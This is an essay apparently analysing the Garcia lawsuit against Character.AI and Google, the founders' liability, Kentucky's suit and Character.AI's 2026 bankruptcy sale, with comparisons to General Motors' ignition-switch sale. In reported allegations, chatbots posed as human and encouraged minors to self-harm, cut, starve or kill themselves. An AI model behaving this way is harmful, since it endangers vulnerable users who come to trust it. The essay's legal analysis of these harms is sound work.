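Garcia argued that Google had supplied a component of Character.AI, as one company might supply the brakes for another company's car. Under Florida law, a supplier can be liable if the component itself was defective and caused the injury. It can also be liable if it took a substantial part in building the component into the finished product and this made the product defective. Neither rule required Garcia to show that Google knew of the danger.

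Conway distinguished supplying a part from publishing an idea. Google had made technology like LaMDA's public, and if Character.AI had merely used similar technology, Google had supplied nothing. She cited a 2010 case in which the court refused to treat brand-name drug companies as suppliers of a label that a generic drug maker had also used.

But Garcia also alleged that Google contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the design, and that without the chips and cloud computing it provided, Character.AI "wouldn't be a product". Conway thought this level of involvement supported the theory that Google had helped build its models into the app. Conway contrasted this with a case about a company that designed car seats with the carmaker Saturn, where the collaboration alone did not count as substantial participation.

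The part of this theory about computing power looks weak to me, because a company that rents out computers does not usually help its customer fit a language model into an app. The part about technology depends heavily on Garcia's allegation that the model was first built at Google, which Shazeer later denied under oath. If he is right, he and De Freitas took published research and their own skill to the startup, and Conway's distinction would probably protect Google. She did not say whether a departing engineer's unpublished know-how could count as a component.

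Garcia alleged that the chatbots were defective because they seemed human. Conway described the harm in the words of the old warning at Google, writing that Setzer had come to "ascrib[e] too much meaning to the text". The warning helped Garcia both by describing the defect and by suggesting that Google had known about it.

### Google as a knowing helper

To claim that Google aided and abetted Character.AI, Garcia had to allege that Character.AI committed a wrong, that Google actually knew about it, and that Google gave substantial help. Even recklessly failing to find out about the wrong does not count as actual knowledge. Conway cited cases in which courts did not treat banks as knowing about a customer's fraud when the banks had missed odd activity on the customer's account.

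Google argued that nobody can aid and abet a product liability offense, because a manufacturer may be liable for a defect it knew nothing about. Conway rejected this argument in a footnote, reasoning that a helper can know a product is defective even if the manufacturer can be liable without knowing.

Plaintiffs can prove actual knowledge with circumstantial evidence. Conway's main example was *Perlman v. Wells Fargo* (2014), in which a fraudster had run a Ponzi scheme through accounts at the bank. One of the bank's fraud investigators had examined the accounts and quickly concluded that the activity was unusual, and an internal report had many entries about the accounts. The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, thought these allegations made it plausible that the bank knew about the scheme.

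Conway thought Garcia's complaint contained something similar. It alleged that Google employees had studied the dangers of the company's chatbots, that internal reports had revealed faults in LaMDA, and that the startup had built Character.AI on LaMDA. If all this was true, Conway wrote, a jury could infer that Google "possessed actual knowledge that Character Technologies was distributing a defective product".

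The comparison with *Perlman* is imperfect because the bank's investigator had examined the fraudster's accounts, whereas Google's researchers had examined Google's chatbot, LaMDA, before Character.AI existed. To conclude that Google knew Character.AI was faulty, a jury would also have to believe that the startup's model shared LaMDA's faults, that the startup had not fixed them, and that someone at Google realized this.

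That last step could be difficult. Suppose that a Google researcher wrote a report on LaMDA in 2020, and that a sales manager who had never read it signed up Character.AI as a cloud customer in 2023. Neither employee would have known about both the danger and the customer. A court might refuse to combine what they knew for a claim that depends on a guilty state of mind, as in the case against SAIC. Conway did not discuss this problem, and she may not have needed to so early in the case.

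Garcia had the reasonable answer that Google could hardly have mistaken Character.AI for an ordinary customer. Its founders were well-known former Google employees whose earlier chatbot Google had refused to release. Their new one had been open to the public for about eight months before the cloud agreement, so anyone at Google could have tried it. Google also received a convertible note, and investors usually look at a startup's product first. This doesn't prove that anyone at Google recognized the danger, but it makes the inference more plausible than the LaMDA reports do alone.

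Conway then considered whether Google's help was substantial. Courts look at the kind of act the helper encouraged, how much help it gave and for how long, whether it was present, its relationship with the wrongdoer, and its state of mind. Google relied on *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), in which the US Supreme Court rejected a claim that social media companies had aided the terrorist group ISIS by letting it use their platforms. ISIS had used the platforms "just like everyone else", and the recommendation algorithms had handled its posts like any others.

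Conway viewed Google's cloud services as different because they were available only to "highly sophisticated parties" and Google had adapted them to the startup's needs. Garcia had also stressed how much help Google gave, how long it lasted and how close the two companies were.

### Why the founders' memories did not matter

Conway did not attribute what the founders learned at Character.AI to Google, and doing so would not have helped Garcia. Setzer died in February 2024 (the order misprints the year as 2025), and Google rehired the founders that August. Both men worked for Character.AI the whole time Setzer used the app, so nothing they learned there could have been imputed to Google before his death.

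What Character.AI's founders knew while they worked at Google, until 2021, might well have counted as Google's knowledge at the time. But it would have added little, because Google already had the reports and the people who wrote them.

A footnote in the order mentions imputation, but in a different sense. Conway noted that if her court had jurisdiction over the founders, it would be because the startup's acts counted as theirs. This has no bearing on whether a large company acquires a startup's safety knowledge when it hires the founders, and the ruling does not answer that question.

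Garcia's lawyers said there was a factual dispute about whether Google had direct access to Character.AI's user data, including Setzer's. This allegation could have produced much better evidence of what Google knew, but Conway considered it only as part of a claim that Google had unfairly kept a benefit, and she warned that the evidence might show it to be untrue. If Google employees had read conversations in which children talked about suicide, Garcia would not have needed an old report on LaMDA. Storing the data would prove much less, since a cloud provider may hold many conversations that its staff never open.

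### The founders and the alleged shell company

Shazeer and De Freitas argued that a Florida court had no power over them because they had no ties to the state. Garcia conceded that the ordinary rules did not give the court that power, and relied on the alter-ego theory. Under this theory, a court can treat a company and its owner as the same if the owner dominated the company so completely that it had no real independence, used it for fraud or another improper purpose, and caused the injury by doing so.

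Garcia alleged that the founders had formed the startup to get around Google's safety rules while protecting Google's brand, and had then returned to Google in a deal that left behind "a shell of a company". Conway thought that allegations in the complaint "conceivably could support" this theory. She denied the founders' request to leave the case, but did so without prejudice, so they could ask again, and gave Garcia 90 days to gather evidence about jurisdiction. The Tech Justice Law Project overstated this ruling too when it announced that the founders "were subject to the Court's jurisdiction".

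Both founders asked again to be dismissed from the case in August 2025. Garcia attached the renewed arguments about Shazeer to her Senate testimony. His lawyers said that the alter-ego theory applies only to companies based in Florida, and that Character.AI was a Delaware corporation run from California. Garcia's lawyers cited a 2021 Eleventh Circuit decision that had applied the theory to the owner of an out-of-state company. They added that the court could exercise jurisdiction over Shazeer without the theory, because he had personally directed the conduct that harmed Setzer.

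The two sides also disagreed about whether leaving Google to escape its safety rules would be improper. Shazeer denies that this was his reason. His lawyers argued that even if it had been, that would not be enough, because Florida courts ignore the separation between a company and its owner only for deliberate misconduct such as fraud, not for negligence or recklessness. Garcia's lawyers replied that the doctrine also covers a comparable "betrayal of trust", and that Shazeer had used the company to pass known risks on to the public.

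I think Shazeer had the stronger argument here. Limiting the owners' liability is a normal reason to form a corporation, and an engineer who leaves a cautious employer to sell something riskier has not necessarily deceived anyone. He may still have been negligent, and an injured user can sue the company for that. If courts accepted Garcia's argument, founders who had worked at a careful lab could lose their limited liability more easily than founders who had never heard a warning.

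The evidence on whether Shazeer controlled the company was mixed. Garcia's lawyers called him its majority shareholder and sole director. He swore that he became a minority shareholder when the company completed its funding round in about March 2023. If so, he did not own most of the company while Setzer was a user, since Setzer started using the app that April. But a founder can dominate a company without owning most of it, and Shazeer's lawyers did not dispute that he had been its chief executive.

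Calling the company a shell in 2024 also seems exaggerated. Shazeer said it had about 150 employees when he left and, as he understood it, enough money for several years. It named a new chief executive in June 2025. The company has since filed for bankruptcy (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026), but a bankruptcy two years after the founders left does not show that they left an empty company.

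Conway allowed the founders to file replies in September 2025, according to Law360's *Character Technologies Defendants Belong In Florida Court, Family Says* (2025). The parties agreed to settle four months later.

### Objections to the ruling

Eric Goldman, a law professor who writes about internet law, thinks the evidence may not support the inference about Google's knowledge. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, he points out that Conway could not consider what Google did about the dangers after 2021, or what Character.AI changed after its founders left. If Google believed that either company had dealt with the problem, it may not have known that the product was defective. Google could have raised this at summary judgment, when a judge looks at the evidence and decides whether a jury needs to hear the case.

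This objection is sound, and it would work even if Google's belief was wrong, because someone who sincerely thinks a product is safe does not have actual knowledge that it is dangerous. But Google would have needed evidence that its staff held this belief in 2023, such as a review of the startup's safeguards. If nobody had checked, Google could still deny knowing about the defect, but it could not claim that it thought someone had fixed it.

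Goldman also worries about the component theory. He asks whether any company that lets others build apps on its language model could now be strictly liable for whatever those apps do. If so, he argues, model developers might stop supplying outside companies and offer only their own products.

His concern is more convincing for a supplier that only provides access to a model than for one that helps design the app. Even the first would be liable only if its model was itself defective and caused the harm, and the same rule already applies to makers of car parts. The threat of liability might also give model developers a reason to tell their customers about known faults, which US law does not otherwise require.

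His more basic disagreement with Conway is over whether courts can separate defects in an app from the ideas it expresses. He has a point about chatbots, because although a missing age check is plainly a matter of design, a character's claim to be human is both a design choice and something the character says.

Two technology trade associations, NetChoice and Chamber of Progress (2025), objected to Conway's treatment of cloud computing. They argued that Google had adapted its services only in the sense that Character.AI chose and configured tools from Google's public catalog, as any business customer does. They cited Google's argument that Garcia had alleged only "a general service, available to numerous other business customers". They said Conway's reasoning could expose companies such as Microsoft, Oracle, Cloudflare and Stripe to lawsuits over apps they have no practical way to monitor.

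Shazeer's declaration, filed two months later, gives this argument some support. If Character.AI ran mainly on Microsoft's and Oracle's computers until March 2023, Google's were useful but probably replaceable.

The trade associations said much less about knowledge, and their comparison of Google with other cloud companies fails on that point. A payment processor that knows nothing about a customer's chatbot cannot be liable for aiding and abetting, however much it has adapted its service. Few providers have tested a similar chatbot, declined to release it, and then sold computing power to the people who built it. Still, even a provider with a good defense may have to pay for months of litigation if a judge accepts a poorly supported allegation of knowledge at the start of the case.

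### The refused appeal and the settlement

Google asked for permission to appeal immediately. A defendant who fails to get a federal case dismissed usually has to wait until the case is over to appeal. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the free speech group FIRE, explains that a judge can allow an earlier appeal on a controlling and debatable legal issue if this might significantly speed up the case. FIRE wanted a higher court to decide whether the First Amendment protects AI output.

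Setzer's parents replied that the speech questions might be "controversial, important, or potentially influential for courts" but would do little to move the case forward, according to *Family* (Mealey's, 2025). Conway refused to accept four outside briefs on the request (Mealey's, *Judge Won't Consider Amicus Briefs In Deciding AI Speech Appeal Certification*, 2025).

She turned down the appeal itself in July. Her reasons, according to MLex's *Character.AI, Google denied immediate appeal in US teen suicide case* (2025), were that the case would continue even if the defendants won the appeal, and that the appeals court would have to analyze the family's factual allegations. The second reason applies especially well to Google's knowledge, because whether a company knew something depends on who read what and when, while lawyers can debate in the abstract what counts as substantial help.

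The two sides had until May 4, 2026, to gather evidence. In January 2026, Google and Character.AI agreed to settle five lawsuits from families in Florida, Texas, Colorado and New York on undisclosed terms. Fortune (2026) reported that the families' lawyers had argued that Google was responsible for technology its engineers had developed while working on LaMDA. A Texas mother who had sued the same defendants similarly alleged, in testimony published by the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025), that Google had "knowingly aided" Character.AI's development.

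No jury heard the evidence about Google, and no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning. Other judges may find that reasoning persuasive, but a trial court's ruling does not bind them. A settlement is also weak evidence of what a company knew, because a defendant with a good case may pay to avoid a trial about a child's death.

The settlement makes the public less likely ever to see the evidence. Garcia told the Senate in September 2025 that she had not been allowed to read her son's final messages, because Character.AI claimed them as trade secrets. Her lawyers had seen the messages and referred to them in a court filing, but the public copy leaves out the text. Trade secret law, which limits what an engineer can tell a new employer, thus also limited what Garcia could learn about the harm to her son.

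### Kentucky's case against the founders

Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued Character.AI, Shazeer and De Freitas on January 8, 2026, within days of the news that the families were settling. It was the first state lawsuit over chatbot harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). Coleman did not sue Google, but Google is central to his account of what the founders knew.

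| | Garcia's claim that Google aided Character.AI | Kentucky's case |
|---|---|---|
| Whose knowledge matters | Google's | The founders' and Character.AI's |
| Where it allegedly came from | Google's research on LaMDA | The founders' work at Google |
| Did it have to move between companies? | No | Yes, with the founders |
| Why it matters | The claim requires actual knowledge | The state wants $2,000 for each willful violation |

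The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) thus depends on the idea that people carry safety knowledge with them when they change jobs. Coleman alleges that Google refused to release Meena, an earlier chatbot that De Freitas helped invent there, because it was too dangerous, and that De Freitas therefore knew an unsafe chatbot could harm children. The complaint also alleges that each defendant acted as an agent of the others. Kentucky hardly needs this claim to attribute the founders' knowledge to Character.AI, since they ran the company, but the state may have to address any duty they had to keep Google's findings confidential.

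The published LaMDA paper avoids that difficulty. Coleman argues that the founders had endorsed its safety goals by February 2022, and that they launched Character.AI that September without completing the paper's future work. Listing future research did not commit them to delay every similar product until the research was finished. But the paper describes manipulation and misplaced trust as unsolved problems, and because it was public, the founders can't say that they had to keep this secret from their own company.

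Another part of the complaint gets its dates seriously wrong. In June 2022 a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, said publicly that LaMDA seemed sentient, meaning able to feel and perceive. Google disagreed and fired him. Coleman says Google decided after this not to release LaMDA, and that the founders then left despite knowing about Google's concerns. But according to the same complaint, they started their company in 2021, so they cannot have learned anything from the Lemoine affair as Google employees.

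Coleman could fix this fairly easily. The affair was in the news three months before Character.AI launched, and it showed that even an engineer who worked with a chatbot could come to believe it had feelings. The founders may well have heard about it, but they would have learned about it from the newspapers, as the public did.

The complaint also overstates Shazeer's public remarks. Coleman alleges that Shazeer acknowledged Google had considered the technology "too dangerous to release". In the 2023 interview that the complaint quotes at length, Shazeer said more mildly that large companies worry about products that can say anything, and that the decision came down to "how much you're risking versus how much you have to gain". These remarks are good evidence that he knew Google saw a risk, but they do not show what he thought the risk was. A company worried about embarrassing headlines might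 reason the same way.

Kentucky will need other evidence of what Character.AI knew after the founders left in August 2024, and it should have plenty. Garcia had sued by that autumn, and several states then began investigating the company. Coleman also alleges that children can get around the company's 2025 ban on open-ended chats for minors by entering a false birthdate. If the company knew about this and did little, the state would not have to prove what anyone remembered from Google.

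In a new filing in October 2026, Kentucky further alleged that Character.AI's chatbots sometimes advised users to cut, starve or kill themselves (Horwitz, 2026, *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges*). Such conversations would help prove that the product was dangerous. To prove a willful violation, the state would probably also have to show that someone at the company had seen them or had been told about similar ones.

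Bot Mutiny's *Kentucky Sues Character.AI and Its Founders Over Child Safety, Complaint Shows* (2026) found no ruling on the complaint in the material it reviewed in December. More states may bring similar cases. Lawyers interviewed for Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation* expected state enforcement to increase.

### How a case about Gemini would differ

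Google's hiring of the founders could matter much more in a lawsuit over its own chatbot, Gemini. Suppose a teenager became dependent on Gemini and was harmed in 2025, when Shazeer was helping to lead work on it. As with Leila's return to lab A, what he remembered from the startup might count as Google's knowledge, depending on whether the 2024 deal had released him from confidentiality.

The family might not need Shazeer's memories to prove that Google knew about the general danger, because Garcia's 2024 complaint had already described it to Google in detail. But that complaint was about another company's app, and it contained allegations that Google disputed.

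Shazeer may have known things that were not in the complaint, such as which safeguards Character.AI had tried and why they had failed. If he had told the Gemini team about a failed safeguard and Google had used it anyway, the family would have strong evidence of negligence and perhaps of something more serious. Their lawyers would want to question him under oath about what he told his colleagues and look for written records of it.

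## Whether responsibility survives a bankruptcy sale

Character.AI is selling its app in bankruptcy. If its chatbot harmed a child, the family may soon find that the company has run out of money and someone else runs the app. Whether the family can sue the new owner instead depends on successor liability rules, which differ inside and outside bankruptcy.

### When a buyer is liable for the seller's past

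When a company buys all of another company's shares, the acquired company remains responsible for the lawsuits against it. A buyer that takes only assets, such as software and a brand, normally does not take on the seller's liabilities. The seller still owes its injured customers and can use the purchase price to pay them, but they may not be paid if it distributes that money to its shareholders and closes.

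US courts recognize four main exceptions, and a license-and-hire deal is unlikely to fit any of them.

The buyer is liable if it agreed to take on the seller's debts, but a large company can decline to. The published terms of Microsoft's deal with Inflection include no promise to pay claims from users of Inflection's chatbot.

A buyer can also be liable if the purchase was in substance a merger, which courts call a de facto merger. Courts look at whether the seller's shareholders now own part of the buyer, whether the seller soon dissolved, whether the buyer took on the debts needed to keep the business running, and whether the same people carried on the same work. The 2024 Google deal closely resembles a merger only in the movement of staff. Dozens of other employees went to Google with the founders, according to *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*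 (Dupré, 2026). But Character.AI kept running its own app for two more years, and many courts will not find a de facto merger unless the buyer and seller share some owners.

The mere continuation exception applies when the buyer is really the seller under a new name, with the same owners and directors, and only one company remains afterward. A license-and-hire deal leaves two companies, so the exception rarely applies.

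The last exception covers deals made to escape the seller's debts. A buyer that paid a fair price has a good defense, and Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion.

California has a fifth exception. In *Ray v. Alad* (1977), a man fell from a defective ladder whose maker had sold its factory, name and customer list and then dissolved. The buyer kept making the same ladders. The California Supreme Court let the man sue the buyer, partly because the sale had left him nobody else to sue and partly because the buyer was profiting from the old company's reputation. Google took over no product line, so a family suing Google over the 2024 deal could not rely on *Ray*. The exception fits much better if a company buys the Character.AI app and runs it under the same name, so such a buyer has a strong reason to want a bankruptcy court's protection.

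### How a free-and-clear sale works

Section 363 of the Bankruptcy Code lets a bankrupt company sell property free of other people's interests in it. If a building is mortgaged, for example, the lender loses its lien on the building and is paid from the sale price instead. Courts have disagreed for decades about whether an injured person's claim against a future owner is also an "interest."

Character.AI's case is in Delaware, where the Third Circuit's decision in *In re Trans World Airlines* (2003) settles much of the argument in the buyer's favor. The court held that American Airlines bought the bankrupt airline's assets free of employees' discrimination claims, because those claims arose from running the business that American bought. It also thought that letting these employees collect from American would put them ahead of the airline's other creditors, who could share only the sale price.

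A practical argument also supports this result. A buyer that might have to pay for unknown injuries will offer less, which leaves less for the people already injured. The argument is weaker when most of the price goes to lenders who have to be paid first.

The protection is limited because a court can't take away someone's claim without giving them notice and a chance to object. Notice is especially hard to give to people who have not been hurt yet, since nobody can tell them that they have a claim. In 2012 a federal court in New York let a delivery driver sue the buyer of a truck maker's assets over a 2008 crash, although the assets had been sold free and clear in 2003.

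The Third Circuit considered a related problem in *In re Grossman's* (2010). A woman bought building products containing asbestos in 1977, the store went bankrupt in 1997, and she fell ill in 2006. The court decided that her claim arose when she was exposed to the asbestos, not when she became ill, so the bankruptcy could have wiped it out. Whether it did depended partly on what notice she had been given. A teenager who talked to a chatbot in early 2026 and is harmed in 2027 could be in much the same position.

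### The bankruptcy and the auction

Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) reports that the company told the court that high costs, possible litigation liabilities and dealings with regulators had left it short of cash. The article also relays 404 Media's account of a declaration by the chief executive, Colin Adams. In August, the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. It spent $56.1 million on computing power and $19.7 million on staff in the first eight months of the year.

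Adams also stated in the declaration that many employees had quit because they doubted the company would survive. Some of them presumably knew which safeguards had failed and why. According to Adams, the company had also stopped developing its own foundation models, the large general models behind its characters, and was adapting models that other developers had made freely available. A test result from 2023 may therefore describe a model that the app no longer uses.

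Disney made the opening offer, called a stalking horse bid, for part of Character.AI, which set the minimum for an auction. For the app itself, the company chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had existed for one day. Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that Character.AI tried to keep the buyer's backer secret. The judge would not approve the opening bid without disclosure, and the company identified the backer as Octave Advisors, an investment firm.

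The auction took place on December 1. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company's own statement, names both opening bidders as winners.

| | Smirks and Pangs | Disney |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Over $32 million in cash and other consideration | $20 million |
| Technology | The AI models, app, website and brand | A non-exclusive, perpetual license to some of it |
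| User data | Adults' accounts and chats | None |
| Legal claims | Not described | Certain claims that belong to the company |

The Smirks and Pangs bid includes $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The bid also covers 58 contracts for servers and AI infrastructure.

The company has not said which of its claims Disney is buying. Buyers in bankruptcy often purchase claims against themselves so that nobody can bring them later, and Disney clashed with Character.AI in 2025 over characters that users had copied from Disney films.

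Neither sale is final. Judge Brendan Shannon is due to consider them on December 7 and 8, 2026, and the company hopes to complete both by the end of the month.

The two bids total $44.7 million in cash. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* puts the company's debts at more than $50 million when it filed. If losses continued at August's rate, the company would also lose over $20 million between the filing and the end of December. Someone injured before the sale will probably have to share what is left with the company's suppliers, unless insurance covers the claim.

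### What Smirks and Pangs asked the court to approve

Smirks and Pangs signed a contract on November 16, when its offer was still $10 million. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the deal depended on a court order finding that the buyer has no liability for "any user interactions" with Character.AI before the sale closes. The order also had to let users' chats move without their further consent, and could not impose duties the buyer had not accepted.

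Character.AI made statements in the contract about users' consent, age checks, minors and its dealings with state officials. These statements lapse at closing, so the buyer will probably have no claim under the contract if one turns out to be false. That gives the buyer a good reason to check them beforehand. The buyer made no commitment about safety or privacy after the sale. The terms may have changed when the price tripled.

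Rijo (2026) reported in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that an earlier template for the contract transferred everything "as is". A buyer on those terms has to find a product's faults itself, which makes incident records more valuable to it. However, the company's announcement of the winning bids does not mention test reports, records of harm or failed safeguards.

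Some safety knowledge would move with the users' accounts. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026), citing California's attorney general, reports that the data for sale includes risk scores that Character.AI gave to users it had flagged. The new owner could use a score to recognize that a user may be in danger, but only if someone can explain how the old staff calculated it and what they did when it was high.

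Disney's license excludes the app and users' chats, but it comes with a transition services agreement, signed before the bankruptcy, under which Character.AI was to provide services to Disney. Character.AI's blog post *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) lists that agreement and various releases (promises not to sue) among the terms the court would approve. Disney could therefore get technical help with the technology while the evidence of how it affected children stays elsewhere.

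### The states' objections and the company's answer

In October, 39 states and the District of Columbia asked the court to protect children and consumers in any sale. The group had grown to 42 attorneys general by late November, when it opposed the sale of the app and its data. Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* reports that the group included Kentucky, which is suing the company, and Florida, where Sewell Setzer lived.

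The states' main concern is the sale of users' chats. *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats* (Duncan, 2026) reports that the sale as first proposed covered more than 21 million US accounts, including over 2.1 million registered to minors, and would not have required the buyer to honor users' requests to delete their data. The states separately objected to Disney's license.

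They went further in a November 20 filing, asking the judge to exclude certain kinds of sensitive data and the models trained on them. *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) explains why deleting the chats might not be enough. A model can retain personal details from its training data, and people can sometimes recover them. Even if they can't, the company would still profit from a model it may have improved with data it had no right to use. The Federal Trade Commission has ordered companies to destroy models for this reason, including ones that WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, built with data from children under 13.

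Character.AI replied in its announcement that users' information is moving so that they can keep their accounts and characters, and that this "is not a sale of user data to a data buyer". It also said that accounts of users under 18, and the data associated with them, will not go to Smirks and Pangs.

The second promise addresses much of the states' case, but it depends on the company knowing who is under 18. A child who had entered a false birthdate, as Kentucky says some did, would look like an adult in the data. The promise also doesn't address models already trained on children's chats. According to the states' filings, as Jones describes them, the company told its proposed buyer that it kept records of where each model's transferred training data came from and which consents applied. The judge could ask to see those records before deciding. He can also draw on advice from Lucy Thomson,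 the consumer privacy ombudsman appointed in November by the US Trustee, a Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcies.

Protecting privacy in this way makes safety work harder, because if the children's conversations stay behind, the new owner will start without the best evidence of how the chatbot harmed children. The seller must keep evidence relevant to pending lawsuits, but it has no obvious reason to keep the rest after the sale. An independent custodian could hold the records and let safety researchers study them with names removed.

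### Whether creditors can reopen the 2024 deal

Character.AI's creditors may wonder why a company that received so much from Google in 2024 could not pay its bills in 2026. Part of the reason is the share buyback that Shazeer described, made around the time of the deal, which left less money to compensate injured users.

A bankruptcy estate can recover some payments of this kind. A transfer is constructively fraudulent, even if nobody meant to cheat anyone, when a company transferred property for less than it was worth while it was insolvent or was left with too little capital to operate. The Bankruptcy Code reaches back two years from the filing, to October 12, 2024. The Google deal was announced ten weeks before that date. For older transfers, the estate can use state law, which generally reaches back four years in Delaware and California.

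Creditors would still struggle to win. Google's payment was large, so they would have a better case against the buyback than against the license. The company lasted only two years after Shazeer left, which casts some doubt on his sworn estimate of its funds, but later events could also have caused it to fail.

The company's December announcement mentions no challenge to the 2024 deal. A trustee, examiner or creditors' committee would normally investigate an old transaction, but Bot Mutiny found that when the case began, nobody had asked for a trustee or examiner and no creditors' committee existed yet. Google is unlikely to lead an investigation. It gave up its convertible note in 2024, so if it is a creditor at all, it is probably owed money for something else, such as cloud services.

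The bankruptcy should not protect Google or the founders from users' claims against them. In *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma* (2024), the US Supreme Court refused to let a drug company's bankruptcy plan cancel claims against its owners, who had not filed for bankruptcy themselves, without the claimants' consent. That case was about a plan, not a sale, but a judge would probably also hesitate to cancel such claims in a sale order. Kentucky can also generally continue its case against the company, because the pause on lawsuits in bankruptcy has an exception for governments enforcing their laws. However, it would have to collect any money through the bankruptcy.

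### What General Motors knew before its sale

The 2009 bankruptcy of General Motors is the closest precedent for a sale that passes on a dangerous product, its records and its staff. A new company, which lawyers call New GM, bought most of the old company's business free and clear within six weeks of the filing. In 2014 New GM began recalling about 2.6 million small cars because the ignition switch could slip out of position while the car was moving, cutting the engine and disabling the airbags. A compensation fund later accepted claims for 124 deaths.

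Many people at the old company had known something about the fault. General Motors hired a lawyer, Anton Valukas, to investigate, and his 2014 report describes years of missed chances. An engineer approved the switch in 2002 although it turned too easily. Drivers soon complained that their cars were stalling, but the company treated this as an inconvenience rather than a safety problem. In 2007 a Wisconsin state trooper worked out that a switch in the wrong position might explain why airbags had failed in a fatal crash. His report was in the company's files for years, but its investigators did not use it.

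The engineer had approved a stronger switch in 2006 without changing the part number, so investigators who compared older and newer cars could not see why the newer ones were safer. An expert working for a dead driver's family discovered in 2013 that the switches differed.

Knowledge of the fault survived the sale. At least 24 engineers, managers and lawyers at the old company had known about it, and they all moved to New GM, along with the files.

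### How the courts divided the claims

Robert Gerber, the bankruptcy judge who had approved the sale, ruled on the ignition switch claims in April 2015. He decided that the old company had known enough to owe the cars' owners a recall, and so should have mailed them notice of the sale instead of relying on newspaper notices. But he thought the lack of mailed notice hadn't harmed most owners, because he would have approved the same sale over their objections. The Second Circuit rejected his finding about harm in July 2016.

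| Claim against New GM over the switch | Gerber, April 2015 | Second Circuit, July 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Injury in a crash before the sale | Blocked | Not blocked, because the owners had no proper notice |
| Lost value of a car bought before the sale | Blocked, except for New GM's own conduct | Not blocked, for the same reason |
| New GM's own wrongdoing after the sale | Allowed | Outside the sale order altogether |
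| Claims by people who bought a used car after the sale | Blocked to the same extent as earlier owners' claims | Outside the sale order, because they had no earlier link to the old company |

New GM had already agreed to pay for injuries in crashes after the sale, even in cars the old company had built. It made that promise in the sale process, where state attorneys general and consumer groups had objected to leaving those victims with nothing. The Second Circuit saw such bargaining as a reason to take the missing notice seriously, because the owners of the defective cars might also have won something if they had known about the switch in 2009.

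The appeals court needed to find only that the old company knew or reasonably should have known of the claims, not that a top executive knew about the fault. This test is easier to meet than the one for Garcia's aiding and abetting claim against Google, which required her to allege actual knowledge.

Even without the sale order's protection, people hurt before the sale could hold New GM liable only by showing that one of the ordinary exceptions applied under their state's law. New GM's owners were also largely different from the old company's.

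Gerber dealt with inherited knowledge in a separate ruling in November 2015. He did not let plaintiffs hold New GM responsible for the old company's conduct by calling it New GM's own. But he let them argue that New GM knew what its employees had learned in their old jobs and what was in the files it had received, wherever ordinary law would impute that knowledge. They had to show this for particular people and documents rather than assert that New GM knew everything the old company had known. So a buyer could take over a business free of the claims against it and still be treated as knowing, from its first day, the facts behind those claims.

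That mattered because New GM had its own duties after 2009. In 2015 it agreed to pay $900 million to end a federal criminal case and admitted that it had failed to tell its regulator about the defect from about spring 2012 until February 2014.

### Applying the decisions to Character.AI

The General Motors rulings come from New York and do not bind Judge Shannon in Delaware. The facts differ too. New GM took on most of the old company's staff, but it is unclear how many of Character.AI's remaining employees will join Smirks and Pangs. Car makers also have a legal duty to recall dangerous cars, and chatbot companies have no close equivalent.

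Suppose the buyer, Smirks and Pangs, receives the models and some incident files and hires one of Character.AI's safety engineers. She remembers that a filter fails in long romantic conversations. If she had joined a company unconnected to the sale, her duty of confidentiality might prevent a court from imputing that knowledge to her new employer. But Smirks and Pangs would probably own the secret, so she could tell it everything, and it would struggle to argue that it did not know about the failure.

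If the judge approves the terms in the November contract, a user whom the chatbot harmed in 2025 would first have to get past the sale order by showing that she did not get proper notice. Her argument could be better than it looks, because the company may have had her email address and a risk score that flagged her as a concern. The Second Circuit's reasoning suggests that people like her should get a direct message, not just a notice on a blog. But a high score does not prove that the chatbot hurt her, and the company could reply that it could not have known she had a claim.

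If a user opened an account in 2025 and is harmed in 2027, *Grossman's* might let the new owner argue that part of the claim dates from before the bankruptcy, but that would be a poor defense to most of the claim. General Motors made its faulty switches years before its bankruptcy sale, whereas a chatbot's owner produces each reply during the conversation. If a character encourages self-harm in 2027, the reply is the new owner's product and conduct, and an order about earlier "user interactions" should not cover it. Someone who first signs up after the sale has an even simpler case.

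The free-and-clear order therefore protects Smirks and Pangs most against claims by people who have already been hurt, and much less against claims by people who keep using the app. If the company does nothing, the files and the engineer's memory could weaken its position against those continuing users. A buyer could try to avoid this by leaving the files behind and hiring nobody who had worked on safety. But it would still have read, or had every chance to read, the objections of 42 attorneys general, and a jury might ask why it bought a chatbot with that history and did not test it.
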